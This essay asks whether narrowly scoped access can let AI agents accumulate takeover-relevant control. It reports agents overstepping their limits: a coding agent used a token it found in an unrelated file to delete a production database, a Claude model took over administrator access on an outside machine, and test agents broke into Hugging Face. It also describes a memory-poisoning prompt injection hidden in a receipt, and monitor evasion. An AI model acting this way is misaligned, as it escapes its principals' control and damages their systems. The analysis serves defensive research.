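# Can narrowly scoped access for AI agents add up to takeover-relevant control?

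## What do scoped access and takeover-relevant control mean?

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that takes actions in other software to finish a task. A concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process invoices.

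An agent needs access to an organization's systems to do any of this, and organizations usually limit that access. A support agent might be allowed to read only one customer's records, and another agent might prepare a payment that somebody else has to approve. An administrator can also withdraw the access altogether. Access with limits like these is called scoped access.

The limits on an agent's access matter to a dispute about AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems gain control over human institutions and people cannot take it back. Skeptics argue that narrow, divided and revocable grants of access could never add up to such control. Others reply that they can, when combined with credentials that agents find while working and the trust people place in them. The answer depends on what agents can do with the access they are granted and how much control would count as a takeover.

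### How an agent gets access

Access depends on four things. An identity is a record that lets a system tell one person or program from another. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. A policy lists the actions allowed for each identity or credential. A checkpoint is software that compares every request with the policy and allows or refuses it.

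The model produces text and has no access of its own. A separate program, called the harness, turns some of that text into requests to other software, attaches a credential and feeds the result back to the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from the surrounding machine. Isolation has to come from the environment the harness runs in.

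Suppose a hotel complains to its booking software company that it was charged twice for March. In the design OpenAI recommends, the complaint creates a task, represented by a token that identifies the running agent, the user who started the work and the purpose. The harness exchanges this token for a narrower, short-lived credential for one resource and one action, in this case reading this hotel's invoices. The model requests the March invoices. A gateway in front of the billing system checks that the credential is genuine and current, that the policy allows the agent to read invoices, and that the invoices belong to the hotel that complained. The billing system returns two invoices. The model drafts an apology and proposes a refund, which requires a new grant and an employee's approval. The credential expires when the ticket closes, but a log remains that links the hotel's complaint to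 the agent, the employee and the refund.

Much of this machinery predates AI agents. According to Booth and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to find and call outside tools, relies on OAuth, an existing standard for issuing and delivering authorization tokens. The existing machinery doesn't fully fit agents, and they ask how anyone can apply least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The project page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") at NIST's cybersecurity center, NCCoE, still lists the work as soliciting comments. The sequence above is therefore a recommended design, and actual deployments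 can fall well short of it.

### Scope and effective reach

Scope is the set of resources and actions that a grant of access formally allows. The hotel agent's scope is to read one customer's invoices and draft a reply. Scope can be wider than the task. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoices moving. The vendor and amount may pass the payment checks, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

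Several kinds of boundary keep scope narrow. In the example, all the hotels share one service, and each hotel's separate part of it is called a tenant. A credential for one tenant should not give access to any other. Segmentation divides networks or systems so that access to one part does not give access to the next. For example, a support tool may have no route to the payroll server.

Separation of duties requires two or more parties to complete a sensitive action. In the example from NIST's glossary entry *SoD*, the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organization can enforce the rule in advance, by forbidding anyone to hold both roles, or at the moment of use, as in the two-person rule, where any authorized user may start an operation but a different one must finish it. NIST's control, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53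 AC-5*, is meant only to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion". The control also calls for organizations to look across all their systems, since a violation can span several of them. The rule requires separate identities, but it is an open question whether two agents that run on the same model are independent in any useful sense.

Revocation means withdrawing access so that credentials and sessions already issued stop working. It differs from stopping the agent. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that canceling a credential does not stop work already underway.

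All of these boundaries apply to written grants. Effective reach is everything a holder can get to by using its grants, then using whatever those grants open, and so on. Suppose the hotel agent can also search old tickets, and an employee once pasted an administrator's password into one of them. The password and everything it unlocks are outside the agent's scope but within its effective reach. An administrator can read the agent's scope in the policy but has to trace its effective reach, which can change whenever somebody saves a file or updates a tool.

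OpenAI's guide makes a related distinction between an agent's reachable surface, which is the data, systems, actions and destinations open to it, and its effective blast radius, which is the harm still possible after controls are applied. An agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies may need approval before it sends anything. That approval limits what it sends, but the agent can still read sensitive records, and those could leak through other channels. Permissions that may look harmless alone can also combine, so that an agent with access to sensitive data and a way to send messages outside could disclose that data. An update may give a read-only connector write access.

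An incident from April 2026 shows that an agent's effective reach can far exceed its intended scope. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, describes a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes. After hitting a credential mismatch, the agent searched for another credential and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the firm that hosted his data, but it also worked for the rest of Railway's programming interface, including the command that deletes storage volumes. The agent sent that command once, and within nine seconds it deleted the production database and the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

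Crane wrote in anger, about thirty hours into the crisis, but Railway does not dispute the core of his account. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post for the company, includes the same deletion command. Crane says he did not know that the token's scope was far wider than the purpose he had in mind for it. The agent's effective access included this token even though nobody had issued it to the agent. The agent needed only a readable file and the token, and using them took no hacking skill.

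### Three tests for control that matters to a takeover

Takeover-relevant control is broad, lasts through a determined human response, and gives leverage that people cannot work around. This is a working definition, since the literature has no agreed one. Each of the three criteria is a matter of degree, with no natural cut-off.

Breadth includes both the number of organizations and the number of functions, and one can be high while the other is low. An intruder inside the booking vendor might reach ten thousand hotels but control only their reservations. Access to one hotel group might give an intruder control of its email, payroll and door locks, but no influence on any other organization.

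Access is persistent if people who know about it and try to end it could not do so, even by revoking credentials, cutting connections, shutting machines down and rebuilding them from clean copies. Access that has gone unnoticed for a year has not been shown to be persistent, because nobody has tried to end it. The same is true of access that people tolerate because it is convenient.

The leverage gained from controlling a system depends on whether the people who rely on it have substitutes. If a reservation system fails, hotels can use telephones and paper, with some difficulty. If a region has only one system for clearing payments and no other way to pay wages this week, whoever controls that system can make demands.

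One reason to apply the tests together is that they interact. People often work around a broken system by using somebody else's working one, so wider control leaves them fewer substitutes and gives the intruder more leverage. Persistence depends on whether responders still hold tools that the intruder does not. A worm that defaces a million websites for an afternoon meets only the breadth test. The bar is deliberately high, and a great deal of harm that falls below it is still worth preventing.

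The PocketOS deletion caused harm of that sort. On the Saturday morning after it, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Three months of reservations were gone, and Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings.

The PocketOS deletion fails on breadth because the agent could reach only one company's hosting account, although the damage spread to PocketOS's clients. It also fails on persistence, since the agent kept control of nothing and resisted nobody. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, and now delays such deletions by 48 hours. The deletion also created little leverage, because the rental firms could work, with great difficulty, from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

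### Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control

The nearest published scale is in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) from Apollo Research, which studies deception and loss of control in AI systems. It sorts events into three categories by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Deviation covers limited harm that is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control covers maximal, permanent harm, such as human extinction. The playbook classifies an earlier incident, in which a coding agent wiped a production database against instructions, as Deviation, and the PocketOS case belongs there too.

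The full report, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), derives the scale from other people's scenarios. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. Eight of these landed in the Bounded category and four, all of them extinction scenarios, in Strict. Estimated economic damage in dollars, D, supplies the score:

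score = 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Scores run from 0 for $1 of damage to 100 for $550 trillion. The line between Deviation and Bounded is at about $1.4 billion, a score of 62. A 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation to set the line. The least damaging of their 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71, so none of them is near the line. They say that none of the boundaries is exact.

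The scale is a poor gauge of takeover for three reasons. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, because the scenarios seldom gave enough detail to estimate persistence separately. A ruinous but brief event therefore rates the same as an equally costly one that is hard to stop. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, so a takeover in which people survive but no longer decide anything has no clear place on the scale. Finally, the scale measures damage, which can occur without anyone gaining control, as when a blackout costs billions. Someone could also quietly gain control of many organizations without causing damage until they used it.

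Bounded loss of control therefore includes some events that would pass the three tests and some that would not. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline and begin a gradual recovery. The AI's control clearly has breadth and leverage but falls short on persistence, although how many weeks of resistance should count as persistent is debatable.

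Stix and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the risk now. They find no consensus on which AI capabilities would produce a loss of control, so they focus on three factors outside the model. Deployment context is the use case and its environment. An army might use one system to transcribe archives and another to help select targets, and the risks would be very different even though the environment is the same. Affordances are a system's resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code. Permissions are the actions it is authorized to take. An agent needs both a connection to a website and permission to publish before it can post there. For the hotel agent, the context is customer support at a booking vendor, the affordances are the billing connection and the ticket archive, and the permissions are to read invoices and draft replies.

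An agent's scope is the set of affordances and permissions an organization deliberately grants it. The Apollo report by Stix and colleagues addresses effective reach through the idea of a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable system has acquired, or could acquire on its own, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. They think society will probably reach this state, either because commercial and strategic pressure widens what agents may do or because advanced systems get around their limits. They argue that a loss of control would then eventually follow on most paths, because avoiding it would require systems to never malfunction or become misaligned (have goals that depart from what people intended) while in service. The argument is theoretical and includes no probabilities. It also starts from the point where access is already sufficient,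 and skeptics dispute whether scoped grants could ever bring a system to that point.

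## Why might scoped access rule out a takeover?

The skeptical case rests on the kinds of limits that the hotel agent works under. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

1. Each grant covers one tenant or one function, such as one hotel's invoices.
2. Sensitive actions need a second party, so no single holder can complete them.
3. The organization can withdraw any grant.
4. Access to office systems does not reach the machinery that pumps water or carries power.
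5. Access inside one organization does not open the systems of another.
6. Therefore no realistic set of grants gives an AI system control that is broad, persistent and hard to work around.

Boundaries between tenants and between organizations keep control from being broad, and revocation keeps it from lasting. Leverage stays low because of the need for a second party and the gap between holding an office and controlling the machinery behind it. If a thousand firms each hired a support agent built on the same model, the model would, on this view, hold a thousand small permissions, none of which made any other more useful.

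The premises are about scope, but the conclusion is about control, which depends on effective reach. So a skeptic also has to claim that an agent using all its grants can reach little beyond what they cover. The argument also depends on the word "realistic", because an organization could make an agent the administrator of everything it owns, and the argument works only if few would.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

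The strong claim is that grants of access cannot accumulate, because their boundaries hold whatever an agent tries. The weak claim is that grants can accumulate, but only slowly, visibly and reversibly, so people notice and undo the process before agents gain much control.

Suppose the hotel agent finds the administrator's password in an old ticket. If the strong claim is right, the password gives it no important access, because it has expired or the system also requires a code from the administrator's phone. If only the weak claim is right, the password might give it access to the whole booking service, but the unusual login sets off an alarm and the vendor resets the password that afternoon.

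One well-documented chain from a narrow grant to control of a whole organization would refute the strong claim as a general rule. It would be little evidence against the weak claim, which is about how often such chains happen, how quickly they grow and whether people can reverse them. The weak claim allows exceptions to most of the premises and relies on revocation and on the people who carry it out.

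### Who makes the skeptical case

The broadest version of this argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish capability from power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. The usual worry is that growing capability will give AI systems more power, and that this power will lead to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they want to stop it from turning into power. People who fear superintelligence tend to think this is impossible, so they concentrate on preventing misalignment.

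Their proposed methods include least privilege, monitoring, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They also expect organizations to extend access in stages. If someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it steals them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone trusts it with larger decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is closer to the weak claim and does not depend on the strong one, because monitoring, reversal and circuit breakers catch trouble that has already begun. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They leave military AI out of their analysis and concede that a faulty agent in control of nearly every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They also doubt the version of the second-party rule in which a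 person must approve every action, because they expect the approver to approve actions without checking them or the firm to lose out to a less careful rival. Granting access in stages also takes time, and their observation that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks dates from early 2025.

Developers make a narrower argument about their own models. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models to be unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a claim-by-claim summary on the forum LessWrong, explains that this is because outside use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative. The argument relies on limited access, but it only compares the two settings and doesn't establish a limit on what customers' agents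 could reach.

For use inside the company, Anthropic relies mainly on detection. As the LessWrong summary explains, a model set on harm would probably try more than once, and many of its attempts would fall where monitors are watching. The monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff would then step in. A little arithmetic shows why repetition helps. If monitors catch each attempt with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that they catch at least one of *n* attempts is

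1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in ten chance of being detected, twenty attempts give about an 88% chance of at least one detection. This assumes the chances are independent, but a model that knew where the monitors were could avoid them every time. Anthropic's answer is a separate claim that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The LessWrong summary calls this the most important claim in the report.

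This is again the weak claim, and it starts from wide access. Anthropic's April report on its Mythos Preview model describes the threat as a model with "powerful affordances within an organization" that could tamper with the organization's systems or decisions. The August report considers eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotaged safety research and a model that copies itself to outside computers. None of them is a slow build-up of small grants of access from customers, although the routes through other AI developers and major governments could involve one.

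Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the August disclosures a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. This internal lapse is evidence against the assumption that organizations, even careful ones, always keep access narrow.

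Outside reviewers have broadly agreed with the ratings but criticized the reasoning. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed that an early version of the model had gained unauthorized access to a real outside system in January, during a misconfigured test. Anthropic found the record only in August. METR's statement about public use still stands, but nobody knew about the January incident when METR made it.

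METR's review of the August report is more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sums up the review by saying that METR doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

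During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* called the techniques "mundane" and only the autonomy new. It argued that AI makes attacks faster, larger and cheaper without changing how they basically work, and it recommended the established remedies of least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine accounts. In *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026), Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress said that the agents had exploited the "hygiene failures" that human attackers use every day, and that the story of a rogue AI was overblown. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future blamed governance in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, part of a series on AI hype.

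Several of these writers also note that the test conditions were unusual. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI stresses that the models ran without its production safeguards and that the main model was a research prototype never meant for release. A skeptic can fairly say that an ordinary customer's agent works under tighter limits.

None of this shows that scoped access rules out a takeover, however. Practitioners who call the failure familiar mean that attackers have been combining stolen access for years and that known controls would have contained it. Scoped access would rule out a takeover only if organizations actually prevented such failures, not just if they could.

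### The argument that access accumulates

The opposing argument also has premises that can be checked one at a time:

1. Narrow grants chain, because what one permission produces can be what another needs.
2. The places where agents work contain further credentials.
3. People extend an agent's access when its limits get in the way.
4. Defenders respond more slowly than an agent can move.
5. Therefore effective reach can far outgrow scope, in many organizations, before anyone ends it, and a realistic set of grants could lead to takeover-relevant control.

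Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of chaining when they argue that defenses belong outside the model. Someone planning a phishing attack, which tricks an employee into giving up a password, may ask an AI model to scan social media profiles, pick out targets and write a persuasive email. Each task looks innocent, and the model has no way to detect that they are being combined to cause harm. But a defense outside the model can fail in the same way if it judges one request at a time. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, observes that installing a package, querying a credential store and contacting an outside server all look harmless unless they happen in sequence.

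The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and something similar happened in Anthropic's January incident. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, Claude found a password in a file on the outside machine, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials and changed settings to make access easier. GitGuardian's survey suggests that such credentials can stay useful for years. Of the valid secrets it first found in 2022, 64% still worked when it retested them in January 2026. GitGuardian profits from concern about leaked secrets, but testing whether a credential still works leaves little room for interpretation.

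Like Stix and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor expect pressure to loosen the limits on AI agents. They describe a constant temptation to hand AI systems larger tasks from end to end. But unlike Stix and colleagues, they think the resulting errors will act as a natural check, because badly controlled AI makes poor business sense.

Stix and colleagues take the argument furthest, from growing access to an eventual loss of control. Others accept some of the premises without drawing the conclusion. Futurum's *So This Is How AIs Attack* describes the Hugging Face break-in as the work of a goal-directed system that chained its way through "a structural weakness in how agent identity and access work today". Benny Lakunishok, who runs the security company Zero Networks, told Underhill that the real breach was what happened after the agents got in. Both were discussing intrusions into companies, and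 neither argued that these lead to a takeover. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects a basic premise of their position, that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Even if every premise about access is right, the step from control of many organizations to control of a society needs a separate argument.

### Facts that would decide between them

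Much depends on *m*, the average number of new systems that each compromised system lets an agent enter. If *m* is below 1, chains tend to die out, and an agent that starts with one system can expect to reach 1/(1 − *m*) in total, which is two systems when *m* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *m* is above 1, the chain can keep growing until the agent runs out of systems or somebody stops it. The strong claim requires a low *m* inside ordinary organizations and an *m* near zero across the boundaries between tenants, between companies, and between offices and plants. In real networks, a few administrative systems open a great many others, so an average can hide the routes that matter most.

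The weak claim depends on whether responders can notice an intrusion and close every route before the intruder secures a way back in. Bernstein estimates that the agents at Hugging Face went from one compromised worker process to full administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. GitGuardian cites a 2025 IBM report in which breaches that began with stolen credentials took up to 186 days to identify, though Hugging Face's own systems detected the July intrusion within days. These figures don't settle which side would be faster, because the agents at Hugging Face ran with reduced safeguards and the IBM figure describes earlier breaches at organizations of very different quality. A fair test would pit agents with ordinary production grants against a competent security team and record how long each side took.

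How often agents try also matters. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. An earlier search had missed the transcripts containing the January incident. The wider search covered evaluations, training environments and similar internal records, so it doesn't measure the rate among customers' agents. A low rate among those agents would support the weak claim most, because more people would be free to respond to each incident.

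How well the second-party rule works depends on whether the approver is independent. If the approver is a person, researchers can measure how often that person turns down a bad request. If it is another agent, they can test whether two copies of the same model make the same mistakes, or would cooperate to get around the rule.

Skeptics would have to abandon the weak claim if an agent kept its access despite a determined effort to remove it, or spread through many organizations faster than they could respond. The case for accumulation would be much weaker if chains in ordinary deployments regularly ended after a step or two, or if responders usually cut off the intruder within hours. Leverage needs separate evidence, because a count of compromised systems does not measure it.

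## Can narrow permissions combine into control of a whole organization?

Skeptics and their critics disagree about how far an agent's effective reach extends beyond its scope. For any one organization, a reviewer can calculate this in rounds. Start with the set of things the agent holds directly, R₀. Add everything that those things let it obtain, which gives a larger set, R₁. Then add everything that R₁ lets it obtain, and carry on until a round adds nothing new. Each round is

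Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {x : some rule lets a holder of things in Rₖ obtain x}

and the final set, R*, is the agent's effective reach. A rule is any fact of the form "whoever holds these things can get that one". For example, whoever can read a file can get the passwords in it. If there is a finite number of things to obtain, the calculation has to end, because every round except the last adds at least one of them. The agent could control the whole organization if R* includes the power to administer all its systems.

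### Four harmless permissions

Suppose a company gives an office agent four permissions, none of which would worry an auditor. It can read an archive of old documents, edit the layout of a weekly report, run that report on request, and add members to a project group.

No single employee knows all the other relevant facts about the company. The program that produces the report has its own account, which can read the operations folder, and the report's layout determines which files appear in it. The operations folder contains the password for a maintenance account, which accepts sign-ins only from members of the project group. The maintenance account can reset an administrator's password if the user supplies a recovery phrase, and somebody once filed that phrase in the archive.

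| Round | What the agent gains | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recovery phrase | Reading the archive |
| 1 | Membership of the project group | Adding members to the group |
| 1 | The contents of the operations folder | Editing the layout and running the report |
| 2 | The maintenance password | The contents of the folder |
| 3 | The maintenance account | The password and group membership |
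| 4 | An administrator's account | The maintenance account and the recovery phrase |
| 5 | Every system the administrator can open | The administrator's account |
| 6 | Nothing new | |

No permission gives the agent anything useful by itself. The recovery phrase is useless to an agent that cannot sign in to the maintenance account, and so is membership of the group. Of the six possible pairs of permissions, only the two that concern the report lead any further, and they end at a password the agent can't use. The agent needs all four permissions to become an administrator, so a review that considers them one at a time would approve each one. Trying every combination would be impractical in a larger case, since twenty permissions have over a million combinations. The calculation avoids this by starting from the complete set, which contains every combination.

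Permissions can make each other more useful, contrary to the assumption behind the skeptical picture of a thousand small permissions. This happens whenever a rule requires two things that different grants supply. For two sets of grants A and B, R*(A ∪ B) always contains both R*(A) and R*(B), and it can contain much more.

The example is also somewhat reassuring for a skeptic, because the whole chain fails if any one step does. Moving the phrase out of the archive or the password out of the folder would break it and take only a minute, though noticing that the chain exists is harder.

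R* will be too small if the list of rules is incomplete, and access policies don't record facts such as "the archive contains a recovery phrase." The calculation also assumes that gaining one thing never prevents gaining another. If the company barred anyone who edits reports from joining the project group, the chain would stop at the password, and a calculation that ignored the ban would make R* too large.

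### Can anyone prove that a right won't leak?

Computer scientists took up this problem in the 1970s. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) remarked that folklore was full of supposedly secure systems that were broken within hours. They blamed the lack of proof that such systems were secure. The basic operations of a protection system look simple, but they can interact in very complicated ways, and informal arguments miss some of the interactions.

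The best-known result comes from *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), which describes a system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights, and if they do, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, if Sam creates a file, the table gains a column and Sam becomes the file's owner. Another command lets Sam, as the owner, give Joe the right to read it.

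A command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell that did not already contain it. A state of the system is safe for that right if no sequence of commands starting there can leak it. Sam's gift to Joe is a leak under this definition, though a proper one. To make the safety test useful, Harrison and colleagues recommend first deleting from the table everyone who could pass the right on but can be trusted not to, then asking whether the remaining subjects could leak it among themselves. An organization that uses agents has to decide whether to count them as trusted subjects, and that decision alone can determine whether the test finds the system safe.

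Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a state is safe. Their proof shows that such a system can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one along. The symbol in the cell and the machine's current state become rights the subject holds over itself, and each move of the machine becomes a command. One particular right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

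This result doesn't apply to the reach calculation, because the calculation works through a finite list and only adds to it. In Harrison and colleagues' model, commands can create new subjects without limit, just as a machine can keep moving onto fresh tape. If commands can't create anything, the question becomes decidable, but the answer may take impractically long to compute. Harrison and colleagues also found a decision procedure for systems in which every command performs one operation, though they conceded that such systems are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in the analysis of these single-operation systems, which they corrected.

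Other researchers looked for rules that were simple enough to analyze but still useful. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes the most successful attempt. The model represents the system as a graph whose arrows show who has which rights over what. A party with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds. A party with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Parties can also create new subjects and objects and give up their own rights.

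Under these rules, Ann can gain Ben's right to read the payroll file even if she can only grant rights to him and can't take any from him. She creates a new object, which gives her the rights to take from it and grant to it, and she grants Ben the right to grant to it. Ben then grants the object his right to read the file, and Ann takes that right from the object.

When every party can act, Ann can obtain a right if somebody already holds it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two of them, whichever way the arrows point. Graphs that include passive objects, such as files, need extra conditions. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a test whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

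Snyder also analyzed theft and conspiracy, which both bear on agents. In theft, a party obtains a right that none of its original holders grants away. This is possible only if the thief, or somebody who can pass rights to the thief, can get the take right over a party that holds the target right. Snyder measures conspiracy as the smallest number of parties that must act to transfer a right. Ann's plan needs two, and some arrangements need many. When the parties are people, a high number is reassuring because any of them might refuse or report the others. But if they are agents built on the same model, one weakness or planted instruction could sway them all, and the number would overstate the protection.

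It follows that no tool can certify the safety of every possible system. But Harrison and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe, and a company can make that easier by limiting how rights can be transferred. A permission review also has to cover the rules for changing permissions, because a list of current permissions doesn't show how people could change them. One sequence of steps is enough to show that a right can leak. Proving that it can't is harder, and Harrison and colleagues thought that a short proof probably isn't guaranteed even for single-operation systems.

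The theorem means that a skeptic has to check a company's permissions, or limit how they can change, before claiming that narrow grants stay narrow. It doesn't show that leaks are common. Systems that imitate a Turing machine are unusual, and most companies' permissions may be fairly simple.

### Authorized steps that add up to something unauthorized

The literature on AI agents has a new name for this problem, semantic privilege escalation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines it as a sequence of tool calls in which every call is individually authorized but the combined effect exceeds the intended authorization. It requires no software flaw, and a checkpoint that judges one call at a time will miss it.

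Chu's survey uses a hypothetical help-desk agent to show how this can happen over several weeks. A customer complains about a missing refund and attaches a receipt. The receipt contains an instruction, in tiny text, to remember to approve the customer's future refunds above $500 without verification. The agent handles the complaint normally and saves a note in its long-term memory. Six weeks later the customer asks for another refund, and the agent finds the note in a new session and pays out $2,000. The logs of both sessions show routine work.

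Chu's definition depends on what someone intended to authorize, which is seldom written down, so two reviewers could disagree about whether a given sequence exceeded it. Two other papers avoid this problem by defining escalation more narrowly. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) counts an action as escalation if the agent carries it out on its own and it falls outside a permitted set. This is easy to check, but it excludes any sequence made up entirely of permitted actions. The paper also assumes that agents escalate only when hostile input from outside prompts them to, but the PocketOS deletion involved no attacker.

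*Conflux* (2026) defines an action as escalating privilege if anyone whose information influenced it lacks permission to do it themselves. A sequence of actions escalates privilege only if at least one action in it does. This definition covers the refund, because the customer's receipt influenced the payment and customers cannot approve refunds. It would probably not cover the PocketOS deletion, because the people whose input shaped that agent's work belonged to the company, and its founder had every right to delete his own database. Chu's definition fits the PocketOS case better, because it depends on what people meant the agent to do.

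A series of individually approved changes can also widen an agent's scope or authority. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify their own memory, skills or workflows, calls this "selection-induced boundary drift". The drift increases R₀ in the reach calculation, so a result from January may be wrong by June. The survey proposes requiring an explicit grant before descriptive information can direct a plan or a tool call. Under that rule, the note about refunds could not have directed the agent's actions on its own.

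### Agents that influence other agents

So far the reach calculation has covered what one agent can obtain for itself, but an agent may also be able to steer another agent whose permissions it could never obtain. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege misses this for two reasons. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve somebody else's access (gatekeeping), and what an agent can bring about depends partly on the permissions of the agents it can influence (composition).

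Parisel draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The graph includes only arrows whose influence potential meets a threshold the organization chooses. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. This resembles R*, but with influence over other agents in place of credentials and files.

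The potential of an arrow depends on how far apart the two agents' permissions lie in the company. For two resources, let D be the depth of the smallest unit that contains them both, where the whole company has depth 0, a branch of it has depth 1, and so on. Their distance is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. In Parisel's invented company, a market-risk report in finance and a deployment policy in engineering share only the operations branch, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two equally sensitive resources at opposite ends of the company would be 0.875 apart.

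One of the company's agents needs approval for a release, so it files evidence in a queue. Another agent reads the evidence, and its decision unlocks the release. Both agents stay well under Parisel's limit of 0.5 on the span of permissions one agent may hold or influence, and an ordinary review would approve them. Parisel's test still flags the pair because the requester influences the agent that decides on its request, a pattern Parisel calls decision manipulation. The test also flags an agent that can both influence another agent and authorize its access, and it looks for influence between areas that the company means to keep apart.

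The method depends heavily on the threshold. Parisel sets it at 0.22, exactly the value that separates finance from engineering in the example, so a slightly higher threshold would remove both the arrow and the warning. A very low one could connect nearly every agent that shares a ticket system or message board. Parisel also deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that an agent gains all the powers of any agent it influences. The paper presents the results as reasons for a review and leaves the question of how many warnings would be right to future work.

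### When two parties aren't independent

Separation of duties is the control that should stop such combinations. The standard account of its use in business is a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson. According to *Commercial Security*, they argued that most businesses care more about keeping records correct than keeping them secret. A company can check its records by comparing the ledger with a count of its stock and money. Clark and Wilson named separation of duties as another important safeguard.

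The rule can be flexible enough to let a clerk prepare payment vouchers in the morning and issue checks in the afternoon, so long as the clerk never issues a check for a voucher he or she prepared. To enforce this, the system has to record who did what. With agents, that means recognizing the same agent when it returns in a new session or under another identity.

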